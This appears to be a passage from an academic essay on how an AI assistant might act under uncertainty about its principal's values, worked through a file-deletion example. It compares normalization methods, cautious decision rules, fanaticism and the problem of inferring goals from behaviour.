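One remedy is to choose a plan before hearing the answer and stick to it. The plan to compress the videos whatever the colleague says is worth 0.5 at every value of *q*, so an agent that keeps to it loses nothing. Gustafsson rejects this approach because the agent has to act against its own current ranking after the answer, which is also why he rejects looking back at refused options. A designer may not mind that, but an auditor could no longer predict what the agent will do from its present credences and α without also knowing the plan.

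The designer could instead enlarge the credence set so that the agent's earlier and later evaluations agree. The assistant would treat the chance after a yes and the chance after a no as two separate unknowns, each between 0.1 and 0.9. Before it asks, the chance that the principal wants the videos compressed could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and with α = 0.8 the assistant declines to compress them from the start. It never reverses its plan, but only because it ignores the records showing that half of such principals want compression.

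## Which values count, and in what units

Every result in the file example depends on its payoffs, such as 10 for deleting the files if the principal wants a tidy disk and −6 if she wants everything kept. An agent working for a real person needs a source for such numbers and has to decide which value hypotheses to include in the table.

### Preferences without a scale or a zero

If the assistant knew all the preferences of a principal who wants her files kept, including her preferences among gambles, it would know that deleting the files is six times as bad for her as archiving them. It still wouldn't know whether to write −6 and −1 or −60 and −10, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. In an example from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt,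 MacAskill and Ord, 2020), Alice's and Bob's utility functions don't determine whether the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob.

An agent with one utility function can ignore this ambiguity, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call it unproblematic. It matters once a rule compares payoffs under T with payoffs under K. Multiplying K's payoffs by 10 lowers the α above which alpha-maxmin under complete ignorance chooses Leave from 5/6 to 1/3. It also makes an expected-value assistant with *p* = 0.6 switch from Delete to Leave.

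For expected value, a change of unit works like a change of credence. Multiplying K's payoffs by *k* leads to the same choice as replacing *p* with

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+k(1-p)}$$

With *k* = 10, a credence of 0.6 becomes 0.13, and the range from 0.3 to 0.7 becomes 0.04 to 0.19. A credence range therefore means little until someone fixes the unit. The exception is complete ignorance, the range from 0 to 1, which the formula leaves unchanged.

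By contrast, adding a constant to every payoff under K does not change expected-value choices, but it can change the maxmin choice from Leave to Archive, as it did earlier.

| Rule | Same ranking after multiplying K's payoffs? | Same ranking after adding a constant to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity over the hypotheses themselves (complete ignorance) | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity over a restricted credence set | Not always | Yes |
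| Expected value | Not always | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Not always | Yes |
| Maxmin, alpha-maxmin, hope-and-prepare | Not always | Not always |

In the original example, maxmin under complete ignorance chooses Leave however large K's unit is. When the disk is full and Leave is worth −4 under T, multiplying K's payoffs by 10 changes maxmin's choice from Archive to Leave.

The rules differ because they require different comparisons. Expected value compares differences, such as a gain of 10 under T and a loss of 6 under K. Maxmin compares levels, so applying it requires knowing whether a principal with a cluttered disk under T is worse off than one with an archive under K. Alpha-maxmin requires both kinds of comparison. Unanimity over the hypotheses requires neither, but it doesn't rank any pair of options in the file example.

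### Putting the hypotheses on a common scale

Once inaction is defined, scoring it as 0 under every hypothesis fixes the zero point of each hypothesis's value scale. It doesn't fix the unit, since alpha-maxmin's threshold moved from 5/6 to 1/3 while Leave stayed at 0.

The Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to study negotiations, needs a default but no unit. It multiplies an option's gain over the default under one hypothesis by its gain under the other. Changing K's unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With Leave as the default, the spare drive, worth 9 under T and 1 under K, has a product of 9. The method considers only options that do at least as well as the default under both hypotheses, so without the spare drive, the assistant leaves the files alone.

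Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set each hypothesis's unit by the spread of its payoffs. They mainly study uncertainty between moral theories, which raises the same problem. *Range normalization* scores the best option 1 and the worst 0 under every hypothesis. *Variance normalization*, which they favor, rescales the payoffs so that their variance is the same under every hypothesis. Applying either method to the three original options changes the credences at which an expected-value assistant switches its choice.

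| | Original units | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave is best if *p* is below | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Delete is best if *p* is above | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Range normalization also sets the zero point that maxmin needs. Under complete ignorance, Archive's worst score is 0.5 and the others' is 0, so the assistant archives the files. Because the best score is always 1, maxmin on these scores is equivalent to minimax regret in the normalized units, and it has the same weakness. If the assistant could also wipe the recent files, it would delete the old ones instead of archiving them.

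Equalizing variances doesn't avoid the problem, because the extra option lowers the credence needed for deletion from 0.61 to 0.37. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalization to learning agents unsure which moral theory is right and also found a troubling case in which an irrelevant option affects the choice. According to Armstrong's blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalization that respects unanimous preferences has this defect unless one hypothesis alone determines the result.

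For a cautious agent, losing track of the stakes is worse. If the files include the irreplaceable records and the ranges are made equal, the credence needed to delete them falls from about 0.992 to about 0.67, because the range under K shrinks to 1 however terrible the loss would be.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend equalizing the spread across all the decisions an agent might face, weighted by how likely it initially was to face each one. Losing the records can then count for more under K than a change of wallpaper. They show that normalizing each decision separately can also produce circular preferences. With only two options, every hypothesis gets the same difference between them, so the agent in effect takes a vote weighted by credence. Suppose three equally credible hypotheses rank the options Delete over Archive over Leave, Archive over Leave over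 Delete, and Leave over Delete over Archive. Then Delete beats Archive, Archive beats Leave, and Leave beats Delete, each with two thirds of the vote.

The broader version is hard to apply because a programmer would have to list everything the assistant might ever be asked to do and say how likely each task is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that a usable procedure is a separate question. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but the programmer still needs a usable procedure.

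They argue for variance from a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They measure a theory's influence by the distance between its scores and a set of scores that treats all options alike. With the usual straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. Another measure of distance leads to equal ranges, but they reject that method because of how it treats theories that rate options only as right or wrong. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. With equal ranges, lying to a murderer at the door is as bad under the ban as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so she has to tell the truth.

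They also report the objection that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. This seems decisive when the assistant has one principal. If she would be heartbroken to lose her files under K and only mildly pleased by a tidy disk under T, giving both hypotheses equal say ignores a difference in stakes that the assistant ought to know about. Equal say is much more attractive when two colleagues share a drive, because either could complain of unfair treatment.

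### Measuring values in money

Hypotheses about the same principal usually agree on something, for instance that she would rather have more money. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, use this agreement to avoid the problem of units. Their chooser has a set *U* of utility functions for money, all of which increase with the amount but at different rates. For each function, she works out a lottery's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum that would be exactly as good, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

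$$V(L)=\min_{u\in U}\,u^{-1}\big(E_L[u]\big)$$

In one example, someone faces an even chance of $0 or $10,000 and thinks it could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to her. She will pay at most $3,500. Each of her utility functions gives the lottery a certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum with the same utility as the lottery. Multiplying one of the functions by 10, or adding 7 to it, changes both utilities in the same way, so the certainty equivalent stays the same.

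Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues developed the rule to explain the appeal of certainty. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility rules out this pair of choices, because the second decision only divides both chances of winning by four. The cautious rule can produce both preferences with just two utility functions. In one example, it assigns the 80% chance a value of about $2,904, less than the sure $3,000, and assigns the 20% chance $535, more than the $530 for the 25% chance.

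They also derive the rule from incomplete preferences. They start with a ranking that requires every utility function to agree, then complete it by choosing the sure sum whenever the lottery isn't unanimously at least as good. The only completion that fits ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent. The argument parallels the one Gilboa and his co-authors use to derive maxmin, but it starts from unclear tastes rather than unclear beliefs.

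The rule does not apply directly to the files, because its utility functions all rank sure outcomes the same way, whereas an empty disk is good under T but bad under K. But the assistant can borrow the idea by pricing each option in dollars. Suppose that under T, deleting the files is as good for the principal as leaving them and receiving $10, and under K it is as bad as leaving them and losing $6. Multiplying K's utilities by 10 also multiplies the utility of a dollar by 10, so the loss is still $6.

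Money provides a common unit only if a dollar matters equally to her under both hypotheses. The assistant could instead measure everything in minutes of her time. Suppose a minute is worth $1 to her under T and 20 cents under K, where she is in less of a hurry. Deleting the files is worth 10 minutes under T and −30 under K, and archiving them is worth 5 and −5. Under complete ignorance, alpha-maxmin chooses Leave for every α above 1/2, compared with 5/6 in dollars. Eckersley gives a similar warning about exchange rates between total and average wellbeing. A rate that seems sensible for today's population could make average wellbeing irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population.

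Pricing can supply a unit, but the zero point still depends on a baseline, because each price measures how much better or worse an option is than that baseline.

In a later paper, *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva suggest that caution about utility functions favors whatever a person already has. They use this to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. The explanation may fit the principal well, but an assistant that learned her values from her asking prices could mistake her caution for a strong attachment to her files.

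### When one hypothesis controls the choice

Even with a common unit, the result depends on which hypotheses the set includes. Suppose we add a hypothesis under which the principal needs the files untouched as evidence in a lawsuit, so that archiving or deleting them is worth −1,000. The relative credences of T and K still range from 0.3 to 0.7. If the credence in the new hypothesis can be as high as just 0.1%, Archive's lower expectation falls from 0.8 to about −0.2, and the assistant does nothing under both maxmin and inertia.

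Expected value is less sensitive, but large enough stakes can determine its result too. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are still in the left-hand room. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory of absolute duties.

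| Room | Utilitarian score (99%) | Duty-based score (1%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of the theory it almost entirely disbelieves. Szabo and colleagues call this *fanaticism* and note that maxmin is even more vulnerable to it, because maxmin does not use the credences. They propose either discarding the most extreme scores before averaging or ranking options by their credence-weighted median score. Under the median rule, which they prove is never fanatical, the robot goes left.

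But the median is a poor rule for an assistant that might destroy something. At *p* = 0.6, T has more than half the credence, so Delete's median score is 10 and the assistant deletes the files, even if deleting them is worth −600 under K. A rule that prevents unlikely hypotheses from controlling the choice does so even when one of them is true. Here K's score doesn't affect the choice, though K has a 40% chance of being true. It seems better to ask whether each extreme hypothesis belongs in the set.

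### When behavior fits a goal and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how hard this question can be. In their terms, a planner *P* turns a reward function *R* into the behavior *P*(*R*). For every planner there is an opposite one, −*P*, which does with any reward function what *P* would do with its negative. Two reversals cancel out:

$$(-P)(-R)=P(R)$$

A person who is good at getting what she wants behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly. The Boltzmann model has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. More observations can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same behavior in every situation. Asking the principal can't either, because her answers are part of her behavior.

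The opposite explanation can sound natural. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at the end of a poker hand. She may want to win money and think his cards are probably weaker than hers. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident play that his cards are stronger. In this hand, the two reward functions are opposites. If Alice were a computer program whose variables meant what their names suggest, reading her code might show which one she has. With a human Alice, we would look at how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that already requires assumptions about how people pursue their goals.

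Suppose the assistant keeps every hypothesis together with its opposite, with Leave at 0 under all of them. Let *M*(*a*) be the largest payoff of option *a* under any hypothesis, ignoring its sign. If some hypothesis makes an option worth 10, its opposite makes the option worth −10. Under complete ignorance, an option's worst case is therefore −*M*(*a*), its best case is *M*(*a*), and its alpha-maxmin score is

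$$V(a)=(1-2\alpha)\,M(a)$$

With T, K and their opposites, *M* is 10 for Delete, 5 for Archive and 0 for Leave. If α is above 1/2, every action with *M* above 0 scores below 0, so the assistant always chooses Leave, which scores 0. This includes maxmin, where α = 1. Under inertia, it also always chooses Leave, because any action that is better than Leave under one hypothesis is worse under the opposite one.

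If α is below 1/2, the assistant takes whichever action has the highest stakes, good or bad. Suppose it could reformat the computer, which is worth −50 under T and −200 under K. With α = 0.4, reformatting scores 40, compared with 2 for Delete, because it is worth 200 under the opposite of K, even though it is bad under every ordinary hypothesis. If α is exactly 1/2, all the options tie. Maximality also permits reformatting, because no option is better than another under every hypothesis.

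Minimax regret picks Archive, with a maximum regret of 5, but only because Archive lies halfway between the extremes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general limit. If the agent can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

A single credence doesn't solve the assistant's problem. If it has credence *q* in a utility function *u* and 1 − *q* in −*u*, an option *a* has expected value (2*q* − 1)*u*(*a*). At *q* = 0.5, every option is worth 0. At 0.501, the assistant ranks the options as if it were certain of *u*, and at 0.499 it reverses the ranking. A prior that favors simple explanations would put *q* near 0.5, since reversing both signs adds little to a description. The programming language used for the descriptions could then determine whether the assistant helps the principal or works against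 her.

### Ways to limit the set

An agent can shrink the set by dropping hypotheses that become improbable as evidence comes in, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does with its models of the world. This requires a prior and a model of how people err. A probability cut-off can't separate opposite hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. If the prior favors simplicity, the cut-off may also keep absurdly simple hypotheses, such as that the principal wants nothing, and drop the sensible one, which is longer because it has to describe her biases in detail.

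The agent therefore also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about how people pursue their goals. One is that β is positive in the Boltzmann model, which excludes a principal who systematically gets the opposite of what she wants. Few people would object to that, but finer judgments about what counts as a mistake are more contested. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgments vary between cultures and even within the same person. With this method, the programmer makes them by choosing the prior, the model of error and the cut-off.

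A designer can instead begin with a fixed list of ethical views. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) takes this approach, arguing that neither a single principle nor people's judgments alone will settle divisive moral questions. No sensible list would include the view that suffering is good and happiness bad, so the problem of opposites disappears. But the designer has to assume the list omits nothing important. Ethical theories are also little help in determining whether a particular person wants her old files, so the method suits hospitals and courts better than personal assistants.

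Whoever lists the moral theories decides which views count, and public opinion can then set their weights. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) set each theory's initial credence to the share of people who endorse it, then adjust the credences for the situation. In their version of the robot example, one room holds scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin will save, so they reduce the weight of its utilitarian judgment for that room only.

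Szabo and Modgil show that using different weights for different options can rank one option below another even when every theory prefers it. For example, the quick archive is better than the ordinary one by 0.2 under both T and K. But if the assistant gives T a weight of 0.3 when it assesses the quick archive and 0.7 when it assesses the ordinary one, the quick archive scores 1.0 and the ordinary one 3.2. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data, and don't think they are necessarily a fault. For the archives, though, the reversal is clearly a mistake. If the robot's predictions about an option are unreliable, widening the range of payoffs for that option would be safer than changing the credences.

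Szabo and Modgil also suggest using structured dialogue to learn more about people's ethical views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by a system negotiate the standards it should follow in its particular role. For instance, coworkers who share a drive could agree that the system won't delete anyone's files without notice, even if they disagree about how much a tidy drive is worth. The system doesn't need a common unit of value when the agreed standard settles the matter.

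Deliberation depends on people foreseeing the important cases and arguing honestly. If their statements also determine the payoffs, they have a reason to exaggerate. Equal ranges stop a colleague from gaining influence by multiplying all her payoffs by 10, but she can still gain it by misreporting her payoff for the middle option. Suppose the colleagues who want a tidy drive have 55% of the weight. With honest reports and equal ranges, the assistant archives the files. If those colleagues claim that archiving is no better for them than leaving the files, the assistant deletes the files, their preferred outcome. Armstrong says in his post that no normalization of the kind he considers is immune to lying.

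Which values count depends on the participants and on whoever invites them and sets the rules. If everyone has to agree before the assistant can discard a hypothesis, one stubborn colleague can prevent it from ever changing anything on the drive. Under majority rule, though, the colleague who wants everything kept may lose the protection that planning for the worst case was supposed to give her.
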